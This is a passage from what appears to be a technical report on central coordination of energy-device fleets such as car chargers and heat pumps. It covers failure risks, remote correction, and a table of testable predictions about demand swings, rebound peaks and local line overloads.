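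The coordinator would need to be much more accurate than a typical small operator to offset this. It might be, since it has more data, but its worst errors matter more than its average ones. A faulty update could also reach every device within minutes. If the coordinator went offline, devices that fell back on the same default schedule could start at the same time, even if it had staggered their starts until then.

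Central control makes errors easier to fix. Technicians had to visit Germany's solar inverters to correct their settings, whereas a coordinator could do this remotely. By staggering updates, it could also discover a fault before the fault spread to the whole fleet.

### Testable predictions

The table marks a prediction as derived if it follows from the arithmetic above, as observed if someone has measured the effect in a similar system, and as conjectured if it is plausible but lacks direct evidence. Operators could check the first prediction with records they already keep.

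| Prediction | Status | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| As a fleet that follows one signal grows, successive errors increasingly alternate between too high and too low, before the swings become obvious | Derived | Compare the correlation between successive errors at different fleet sizes |
| If a trial with 10% of users multiplies errors by −0.25, swings start to grow at 40% | Derived, if later users respond like early ones | Expand in stages and measure the multiplier at each one |
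| A coordinator that relies on response data from its trial starts to overshoot more and more once the fleet has more than doubled | Derived, if it tries to remove the whole error each time | Replay the fleet's growth in a simulation with and without updated data |
| Charging prices and waiting-time forecasts that are stable separately can swing when the same cars respond to both | Derived; Alizadeh and colleagues simulated a related case | Disturb one signal slightly and follow both for at least ten steps |
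| Releasing all devices at once causes a rebound under any of the three designs, and staggering the release reduces it | Observed with heat pumps on Bornholm | Release matched groups of devices with and without staggering |
| A fleet that follows cheap hours overloads some local lines while national demand looks normal | Observed with car chargers in Alberta, on simulated transformers | Measure demand on local transformers as well as nationally |
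| Operators with the same model and similar data crowd onto one option, and this does harm mainly when capacity is short | Observed with AI agents that shared servers | Give copies of the operators' systems the same shortage in a simulation |
| Individual instructions make everyday swings smaller but the rare worst failure larger | Conjectured | Compare both the usual and the largest errors over several years |
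| When a coordinator goes offline, identical default settings cause a new peak | Conjectured | Disconnect a small group of devices and record when each one starts |
| After several bad forecasts, fewer people follow a broadcast signal, and its swings become weaker | Conjectured | Track how many users follow recommendations after forecast errors |
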